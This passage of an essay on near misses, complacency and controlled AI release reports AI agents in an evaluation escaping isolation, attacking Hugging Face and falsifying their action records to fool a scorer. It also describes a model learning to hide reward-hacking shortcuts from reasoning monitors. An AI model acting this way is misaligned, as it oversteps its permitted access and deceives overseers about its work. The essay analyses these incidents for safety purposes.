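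In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley told some participants about earlier near misses, then asked all participants to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who knew of the near misses were more likely to choose the riskier one. Their estimate of the probability of failure had not necessarily fallen, but the danger felt smaller to them. Better statistics may therefore fail to correct complacency, because people can accept the number and still feel safe.

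Much depends on what people record, as an invented example shows. Suppose engineers think a rocket design is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. A dangerous design suffers damage on 50% of flights and a safer one on 5%. With either design, a fifth of damaged flights end in disaster, so the dangerous one is lost on 10% of flights and the safer one on 1%.

Suppose a rocket comes back damaged, and two engineers had each put the probability that its design is dangerous at 50%. The engineer who records only that it came back should lower that probability slightly, to 48%. The engineer who also records the damage should raise it to 91%, because a damaged return is ten times as likely with a dangerous design as with a safe one.

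The second calculation requires knowing how often damage leads to disaster. If that rate is unknown, each safe return is also some evidence that the damage is harmless, so a long run of safe returns can reasonably reassure people as long as conditions stay the same. Nobody knows how often a minor AI failure could have become a catastrophe, and conditions change with every model.

Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a study in which members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters chose how much flood insurance to buy. In both groups, people who had a near miss in the scenario bought less, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

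How people hear about a near miss affects the precautions they take. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes a "resilient" near miss, which people see as a disaster they avoided, from a "vulnerable" one, which they see as a disaster that almost happened. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some participants about earlier hurricanes that had narrowly missed. People who heard of an escape without harm took fewer precautions than those who heard about the damage or those who heard nothing. Hearing of a harmless escape made people more optimistic in general but didn't change their appetite for risk.

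Participants in these experiments were mostly making choices about imaginary storms, so they had nothing at stake. Evidence from real hurricanes is less worrying. Dillon cites research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on South Carolina in 1996, where many people had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha before it turned away. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave. So the experiments are good evidence of a tendency, but they don't show how strong it will be when people's own lives are at risk.

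### How NASA came to accept damage

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The design allowed for no damage to these rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one, but the crew landed safely.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed what followed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers investigated the damage, calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, and noted that a second ring backed up the first. They classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with worse damage, they analysed that too and widened the range they would accept. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. People were under pressure to save money and meet a schedule, but they had followed the procedures, and each decision looked reasonable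 compared with the one before it.

The evening before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in unusually cold weather. NASA challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. The next day a booster joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

The presidential commission on the accident found a warning in the records of earlier flights. All four launches below about 18°C had suffered O-ring damage, compared with three of about 20 in warmer weather. In the argument before the launch, engineers had concentrated on the flights with damage, which had occurred on both cold and warm days, so temperature seemed not to matter. The pattern appeared only when the flights without damage were also counted.

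NASA redesigned the joint after *Challenger*, but it kept treating other damage in much the same way. Foam regularly broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch, and *Management Insights* says NASA's engineers and managers seemed to worry less about it with each successful mission. In January 2003, according to The Daily Texan's *Researchers study shuttle explosions to explain why organizations repeat mistakes* (2016), a suitcase-sized piece damaged *Columbia*'s wing 82 seconds into the flight. Another seven people died. ScienceBlog quotes the accident board's finding that NASA had "conflicting goals of cost, schedule, and safety" and reports that it put the first two ahead of safety.

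NASA had fixed the part that failed but not the habit of reasoning that let it fail. AI developers can easily make the same mistake by training a model out of one bad behaviour without asking why their tests missed it.

### Would people recognise a warning from AI?

A warning shot is an AI incident, short of catastrophe, that leads people to take the larger danger seriously. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, objects that under this definition, whether an incident is a warning shot depends on how people interpret it. Someone who already fears AI sees a warning in an incident that others dismiss as a minor bug. Gwern's example is Sydney, the early Bing chatbot, whose threats against users were funny because it couldn't carry them out. Weak systems tend to fail in amusing or clumsy ways, so developers patch the fault and people get used to such failures.

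Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to react slowly for a similar reason. They point out that models have already tried to escape from laboratory settings, though rarely and in contrived situations, and that the world responded with "a collective shrug". A slightly better attempt later may seem like old news. If a weak AI did cause a disaster, developers could argue that the remedy was a smarter AI that makes fewer mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the most advanced AI development now, and think waiting for a minor catastrophe to persuade people is a bad plan.

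Other people value AI failures less for frightening politicians than for letting engineers learn exactly what went wrong, as they do after an air crash. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI developers don't understand their systems well enough to do this. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 on the ground in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. When a model misbehaves, its developer can't trace the cause that precisely, so the developer retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

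That reply is right about the inside of a model, but engineers can learn from failures without seeing inside. Aviation has become much safer against human error, although nobody can trace a pilot's mistake to particular brain cells. Investigators studied what pilots did, then changed checklists, instruments and the wording of instructions. AI developers can similarly improve their test environments and limit what a model can access. The comparison weakens over time, because pilots don't become several times more capable each year or look for ways around the checklist.

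A more hopeful view is that an incident short of catastrophe could change people's minds if someone explained it well, because many of them haven't paid attention to AI. This is compatible with Gwern's point, since people would draw the conclusion from the explanation and not from the incident alone. It also fits Birkland's research, in which people who had prepared for a crisis benefited most from it.

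### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began an evaluation in which tens of thousands of AI agents had to exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

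The trouble began mostly with agents that OpenAI had accidentally given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up their message board they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject improperly obtained answers. Hundreds of them worked together on ways to deceive it, and most of those that broke into Hugging Face were looking for clues about how the scorer worked.

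The agents' reasoning showed they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, mainly because they thought it would be useful and wanted to help their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the board at the height of the attack quickly took part, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, also describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out.

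Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, an AI agent had tried to falsify its own record by making it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases they saw were small. The changes were meant to fool the scorer rather than humans, but humans would have read the same altered records.

The attack had declined by the morning of 12 July. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to many agents, including the main coordinators, having reached the end of their runs, and to the attack having yielded little that helped them cheat. Since neither was a safeguard, the incident was closer to what Dillon calls a vulnerable near miss than a resilient one, although the break-in at Hugging Face was real and so not a near miss. A spokesman could still describe the incident as a resilient near miss because the attack faded within about two days.

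*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* compares the attack with the cheating that developers had reported six months earlier, when single agents altered a test or opened an answer file. By that standard, Cotra writes, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody can measure that, though, and these agents made little effort to hide from people or to stay in OpenAI's systems for long. Cotra predicts more specifically that by about the end of February 2027 the best agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Those agents might hide better, so Cotra isn't sure that people will get another warning as clear as this one.

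### What the investigation added

Before the investigation, Cotra had assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answers and that only a few had escaped their test environments. A developer that believed this might have locked up the answers and considered the problem solved. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand transcripts and six days on its premises, and they found a different motive and a much larger group. People who treat incidents as case studies hope for this kind of learning.

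It still falls well short of an air-crash investigation. OpenAI chose to invite the investigators and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal important to their conclusions. They studied only 7–13 July in depth. Their remit excluded earlier incidents during training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. In that intrusion, according to OpenAI's account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July and retrieved private grading code.

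The earlier incidents matter most for telling correction from complacency. If OpenAI's staff had already seen agents break out during training and carried on, the July incident would look more like the Challenger O-ring case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need to find out: complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run every model involved, and searches of the training data to see how often similar incidents occurred there. A LessWrong commenter wanted the law to require access like the NTSB's after any sufficiently serious incident.

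### What changed, and what people only said

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". By Gwern's argument, this shows what the company concluded, but we have to look at its conduct to see whether that conclusion had any effect.

OpenAI did change some of its conduct. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). A month later a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In November it introduced new safety rules, including a ban on live internet access during frontier training.

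The second pause is evidence for both sides. A model had got past its limits again about two months after the break-in, so the first repairs hadn't been enough. But OpenAI responded more strongly to what seems to have been a smaller event, whereas NASA engineers accepted more O-ring damage as it got worse. Both pauses also set OpenAI back against its competitors, which makes them more convincing than a statement. We still lack a repeat of the July test under the new rules, with results that outsiders can check.

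Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If so, OpenAI also has to change what its models are inclined to do. The agents' reasoning shows why they joined in, but finding out how their training produced those inclinations would take the deeper investigation that METR wants.

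Governments have done less so far. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The lawsuit could bring out documents and may end in penalties, but its claims are only allegations for now. The European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic and plans to open formal investigations of both as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Neither the lawsuit nor the European inquiries had produced a new legal requirement by early December 2026.

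That isn't slow by historical standards. The aviation reporting system came 16 months after the Dulles crash and the Oil Pollution Act came 17 months after the spill, while less than five months have passed since the break-in. But AI systems change faster than airliners or tankers. Europe could act sooner mainly because it had already passed its AI Act, as Birkland's work would lead us to expect.

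In October, Altman argued that guaranteeing no major hacks would require giving up too much, which suggests complacency. He may be right about the trade-off, and his company was tightening its controls at the same time. But people who come to see each hack as a normal part of progress are accepting a wider range of failures, as NASA's engineers did.

### A failure in testing, not in public use

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and at least one of the models behind them was internal, so the failure didn't depend on releasing a model to the public. Ordinary customer use might never have revealed it, because it took a very large number of agents running in parallel, many of them on impossible tasks.

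Defenders of early release could plausibly answer that the lesson spread because the damage reached another company. The earlier incidents in training had drawn far less attention, and without an outside victim OpenAI might have said less about what happened in July. But this supports requiring developers to disclose serious incidents and let others investigate them, which a government could do even for models that nobody can buy. Failures that harm no outsider or leave no visible trace are harder to learn from, whether or not the model is on sale.

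The incident also weakens the comparison between withholding a model and leaving a forest unburnt. A developer has to run a model to test it, and a capable agent may reach the outside world during the test. Hugging Face suffered some of the harm from an experiment it hadn't agreed to join. Since developers will test their models whether or not they release them, the break-even calculation for early release should leave out both this sort of harm and the lessons from it.

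## How could early release build up risk out of sight?

The break-in at Hugging Face left transcripts for investigators to read, but early release could also make serious harm more likely while nothing visible goes wrong, much as piles of wood smouldered under the snow at Calf Canyon. Doctors or engineers may lose skills they will need when the AI fails. Organisations may rely more and more on a system because it usually works. Developers may train away the signs of a fault without fixing the fault, and competition may cut the time they spend looking for it. Researchers have measured skill loss directly, though they disagree about the result. The evidence on the other mechanisms is less direct, and some of it comes from studies of floods.

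### Skill loss in Polish and Norwegian clinics

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to get less cancer later. In trials, AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen usually raises the rate. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had used such AI performed without it in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

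Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021. It switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors kept working both with and without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practising for nearly 28 years on average.

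With the AI on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. A trial comparing AI days with non-AI days would have measured a gain of about three points, even though both rates were below the 28.4% doctors achieved before the AI arrived. The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in earlier trials may have arisen because doctors in the comparison group had also got used to AI and did worse without it.

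Other things changed at the clinics in the same months. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that a heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate by itself. Osmani also doubts that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed at about 0.06, so doctors may mostly have missed the less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas were so rare that a change could easily have gone undetected.

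A Norwegian trial then looked for lasting damage and found none. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, which is slightly different from the earlier measure.

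| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. But these results don't rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and that group also had an average of about 17 months of extra practice in which to improve.

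The two studies may both be right, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Norwegian team, including Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, thinks the loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would help a clinic that decides to give up its AI. It would help less in a sudden outage, because a doctor who needs several weeks to recover the habit of searching would have to work without it at first.

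Some doctors object to calling this a loss. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn to something else, as they did with calculators. The change becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities staff need when the tool is missing or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, which now needed testing.

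Nobody has yet done so decisively. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. But in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, though their study covered only six doctors.

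Trainees might be the most worrying group, because they can fail to develop a skill without any visible decline in their performance. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", in which AI does the thinking that would have built the ability, and "mis-skilling", in which people absorb the AI's mistakes. A hospital can compare an experienced doctor's results with that doctor's earlier ones, but it has no such baseline for a trainee. As older staff retire, it may come to regard the trainee's level as normal.

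A polyp detector is a narrow medical device, so we can't infer from its effects on doctors how chatbots affect lawyers or programmers. But if the Polish result is real and general, it weakens the argument that society gains readiness from each year it lives with weak AI, because people would be forgetting how to manage without AI while they learned to use it. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the more widely companies' AI agents spread, the more customers' dependence on them becomes a background condition for later failures.

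### The levee effect

Flood managers have long known that flood protection can increase flood damage. A levee, or flood bank, keeps ordinary floods off the land behind it. The land then looks safe, so people build on it, and a flood high enough to overtop or break the levee does more damage. The geographer Gilbert White described this in *Human Adjustment to Floods* in 1945, and it later became known as the levee effect.

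Suppose a river floods 100 houses one year in ten, an average of ten houses a year. A levee cuts the chance of a flood to one year in a hundred, and the average falls to one house a year. If builders then put up another 900 houses behind the levee, the average returns to ten. But the town will now usually go decades without a flood, and when one comes it will hit 1,000 houses.

Ding, Lin and colleagues measured the effect across the United States in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (2023). After levees went up, building on the flood plains behind them accelerated by 62%, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. General growth therefore explains part of the rise but not all. Engineers may also have chosen to protect places that were about to grow anyway, in which case the levees would have caused less of the rise than these figures suggest.

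After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, Congress authorised a large new system of flood defences. Raymond Burby reports in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006) that planners expected 79% of the project's benefits to come from new development that the defences would make possible. In 2005 the defences failed during Hurricane Katrina, and water covered about 80% of the city.

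AI that is right most of the time could have a similar effect, because people may check it less closely and use it for more. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms became significantly worse at spotting cancer when they expected AI to help. In a letter published alongside the one from van de Sande's group, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov describe research in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. They infer that the doctors were waiting for the AI's markings instead of searching. Allan Tucker of Brunel University, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggests that agreeing with the AI may also seem less risky, because a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision.

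A hypothetical office shows how this could add up. Its AI drafts 1,000 documents a week and makes a serious error in 5% of them. Staff expect mistakes and catch 80% of the 50 errors, so ten reach customers. A better model then makes errors in only 0.5% of documents. Staff now rarely see an error, so they read less carefully and catch only 20%. Meanwhile, the office has expanded its use of the AI to 5,000 documents a week. Of the 25 errors in those documents, 20 reach customers, twice as many as before, even though the error rate has fallen by 90%.

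The number of missed errors could easily have fallen instead. If the office had kept to 1,000 documents, only four would have got through, even with the careless checking. Levees can also be worthwhile despite the levee effect, because people benefit from living and working on the land. People go wrong when they treat a smaller chance of disaster as zero, or when somebody else will pay for the damage.

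Defenders of early release can also argue that weak models protect well against overconfidence. Early chatbots made so many obvious mistakes that users had reason to check them, whereas people whose first AI system was polished and reliable would have no memory of such mistakes. This is a fair point about the first few releases. But over a series of releases, users move from a model they have to check to one they hardly need to, and nothing at any step prompts them to ask how much now depends on it. Lawyers were still citing invented cases long after *Mata v. Avianca*, which suggests that the early lesson doesn't always stick even while mistakes are common.

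The comparison with levees may make AI look safer than it is. A broken levee floods one valley, but if thousands of offices use the same model, one bad update or outage can affect all of them on the same day, and the staff of one can't help another. The exposure is also harder to see. A planner can count the houses behind a levee on a map, but nobody keeps a map of the services that would stop without a particular model.

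Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect later reversed, which they attribute to tighter rules on building on flood plains. So protection need not draw people into danger if someone limits what they build behind it.

### Training away the signs of a fault

AI developers often read what a model writes while it works through a problem, in case it is planning to cheat. The usual worry is reward hacking, in which the model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its answers, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by taking the shortcut and not mentioning it.

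Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the scoring ignored the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty in the scoring very probably caused the change.

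If the 26% rise in suspicious features means 26% more shortcuts, silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were openly mentioned. At the end there would be 126, about 46 silent and 80 mentioned. The number mentioned would have fallen by only about a tenth, much less than the 61% fall in the vocabulary, perhaps because the model mentioned them more briefly or in words that Google wasn't counting.

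This resembles suppression bias, since in both cases people remove what is easiest to catch and are left with a larger proportion of what is hardest. But crews who put out mild fires don't create extreme ones. If the estimate above is right, the training removed some visible shortcuts and taught the model to take others silently, so hidden shortcuts grew in number as well as in proportion.

The result is also limited evidence about early release. It came from a training error in a small run that did not contribute to any product, and the public never used the model. Google could have made the same mistake with a model it never meant to release. Public release would matter only if it led developers to train this way, for instance if embarrassing transcripts drew complaints and the quickest fix was to train models to stop writing such things. That is plausible, but Google's experience doesn't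 show it happening. Dragan and Popa cite the run to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Developers can also reply that their models are cheating less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) discusses a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good evidence of progress if the testers looked for cheating in the work itself, but if they relied on the models' own accounts, it could also mean that the models hide their cheating better.

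A released model can have a hidden ability even without such an error in training. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling what its written reasoning contains, better than any current model. People learnt this only later, because no test for this ability existed when Google released the model. Early release did some good here, since researchers still had access to the model once they had devised the test. Until then, people who monitored the model by reading its reasoning trusted that method too much.

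### What ChatGPT did to the race

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, calling it a research preview. Three weeks later the New York Times reported that managers at Google had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper reported that Google planned to unveil more than 20 new AI products that year. According to an internal presentation, Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. It also set up a faster process for reviewing whether its products are fair. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google.

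Anthropic's schedule gives clearer evidence because the company explained its decision. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It started offering Claude to customers in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and what the public already had was smaller. Another company's release had changed when Anthropic, a cautious competitor, thought it responsible to release its own model.

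In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, private investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*. Private investment in AI as a whole fell that year, so some investors were moving money from other kinds of AI. But the change lasted. Revenue at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, rose from $5.9 billion in the quarter that ended a month before ChatGPT's release to $57 billion in the same quarter three years later.

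This becomes a hidden risk if companies save time by cutting work that nobody immediately misses, such as testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automated tests can quickly find the problems they were designed to find, but they can still miss ones that take a person two months to discover.

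OpenAI's reasons for releasing ChatGPT suggest that the race had already started. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's staff had put ChatGPT together in about two weeks, because executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. GPT-4 had finished its main training in August 2022. Google had a capable chatbot that it had not released, Stable Diffusion was already public, and Meta had put a language model for scientists online in November 2022 and withdrawn it after three days. If OpenAI had waited, another company would probably have had a similar success within a year or two.

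Figures on computing also support this reply. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If ChatGPT had suddenly sped up development, we might expect a jump in 2023, but there was no obvious one. However, Epoch AI also found that the cost of the largest training runs had been rising about 2.4-fold a year, or nearly 14-fold in three years. ChatGPT may have mattered more by keeping investors paying for this growth than by speeding it up. Without a product that hundreds of millions of people used, they might have stopped, and the growth would have slowed.

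So the release almost certainly brought forward other companies' products, probably by months, and it may have brought forward the development of stronger models, though nobody can measure by how much. The difference matters for the earlier calculation, in which it was easy to make up two lost years out of ten by learning faster, but not five. Most of the companies that ChatGPT startled are already racing, so another early release in 2026 would probably accelerate them much less than ChatGPT did.

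### Signs that would come before an accident

Counting accidents would reveal all four kinds of risk too late. For each kind, people could measure something else while the AI still appears to be working well.

| Risk | What to measure | Sign that the risk is growing |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Staff's results with and without AI, kept separate | Unaided results fall while the overall average holds or rises |
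| Growing exposure | Share of planted errors that staff catch; how long a service can run without its AI | Staff catch fewer errors, or the service fails sooner, as use expands |
| Concealed faults | Shortcuts found by inspecting a model's work, set beside those it mentions | The unmentioned share rises |
| Racing | Time and planned tests between finishing a model and releasing it | Developers drop or shorten tests after a rival's launch |

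van de Sande and colleagues recommend the separate audits for hospitals, along with regular periods of work with the AI switched off. The separation is essential. Suppose a clinic's doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI, and now find them in 33% with it and 22% without it. If the AI works on 98% of days, the clinic's overall rate is 32.8%, and its managers will see an improvement of nearly five points. The decline would appear only in the 2% of examinations that they have no particular reason to look at. For trainees, who have no earlier results of their own, the clinic could compare their unaided work with that of previous trainees at the same stage.

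Airports already test screeners' attention by using software to insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of ordinary bags and checking how many the screeners spot. An office could do the same with false figures in AI drafts, as long as somebody removes them afterwards. To measure its dependence on AI, the office would have to switch the AI off for a day and see what stops. Company documents are a poor substitute for these tests. Simons and colleagues tried out their indicators on Microsoft's public documents, which can show what monitoring tools and guidance the company offers its customers, but not whether a customer could get through a week without its AI agents.

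Concealed faults are the hardest to track because measuring them requires evidence from outside the model. Google could estimate the share of shortcuts that went unreported only because it could recognise signs of them in the finished solutions. A legal opinion or a research plan may not contain such signs. A sharp fall in reported shortcuts should therefore prompt a check of the work before anyone treats it as an improvement. Researchers can also run new tests on models already in use because, as Gemini 3.1 Pro showed, a model can have an important ability for months before anyone knows how to look for it.

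Only the developers know how long they spent testing a model and which tests they left out, so outsiders would need them to publish this information. A shorter testing period isn't necessarily worse if the tests have improved, as OpenAI says its tests have. One way to check is to count the serious faults found by users or outside researchers after each release that a planned test would have caught. If that number rises as the testing period shrinks, the company is saving time at the expense of safety.

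## What conditions and monitoring would a controlled AI release need?

Measuring the signs of hidden risk helps only if people have agreed beforehand how to respond to them. Fire managers do this before they light a prescribed burn. Their rules, including those the Forest Service tightened after the Hermit's Peak fire, suggest eight conditions for releasing an AI system. The leading American developers now meet several of them at least in part, mostly by choice. The largest gaps are in the conditions that involve people outside the companies.

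| Condition | For a prescribed burn | For frontier AI, December 2026 | Does American or EU law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written limits | Prescription for weather, fuel and staffing | Capability thresholds with matching safeguards | Partly; companies choose the limits |
| Sign-off outside the team | Second burn boss, then a manager | Internal safety group, company leaders, board committee | No |
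| Small trial first | Test fire | Use by staff, then by selected partners | No |
| Standby capacity | Contingency crews within 30 minutes | Response teams inside the company | No, and nothing similar exists for outsiders |
| Tested way to stop | Crews hold the line and put the fire out | Central halt for research; withdrawal of hosted models | No, and it can't work for open weights |
| Watching afterwards | Patrol until the fire is out | Monitoring of models and accounts | Partly; nobody has to track lost skills or dependence |
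| Public review | Review of every declared escape | Company disclosures and reports to regulators | Partly; no independent crash-style investigator |
| Payment for those harmed | Public fund after Hermit's Peak | Lawsuits | Only through ordinary liability |

### Limits on going ahead

A burn prescription is useful because other people can check it. The prescription for Las Dispensas set a minimum humidity of 12%, and investigators could later show that the air had been drier. AI developers also have written limits, but theirs are harder to check. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development.

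The Critical rule first applied to a real model in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it had the right tools and access. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and then released Astra. The threshold therefore changed how the release happened, but OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were sufficient.

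California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes it easier to punish a developer for breaking its commitments, but the developer still writes them. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that relates its practices to that law and to the EU's code of practice. OpenAI also wants developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

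OpenAI's thresholds describe only the model, whereas a burn prescription also describes the site, because a flame that is safe in damp grass is dangerous in dry brush. An equivalent rule for AI might keep a model like Astra restricted until, say, 80% of hospitals can install an urgent patch within a week.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a broader limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would agree on the limits and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities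 for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The Forest Service's acreage targets have a similar weakness.

Under its newest limits, Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their own successors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. On Häggström's optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, the waits would total 84 days. Anthropic does call the wait an experiment and a "first small step".

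Anthropic has also postponed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing capabilities to alignment and similar work. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic therefore slowed down without first having an accident, which NASA failed to do.

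But a burn boss waits until conditions are within the prescription, and 14 days may be too short or longer than necessary. Anthropic came closer to that rule when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. The 14-day wait would be a better safeguard if Anthropic published which test results would extend it.

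A company can also withdraw a voluntary limit. Anthropic once promised to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, but Semafor reports that it dropped the pledge. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A law binding all competitors would remove that reason.

### Who can refuse

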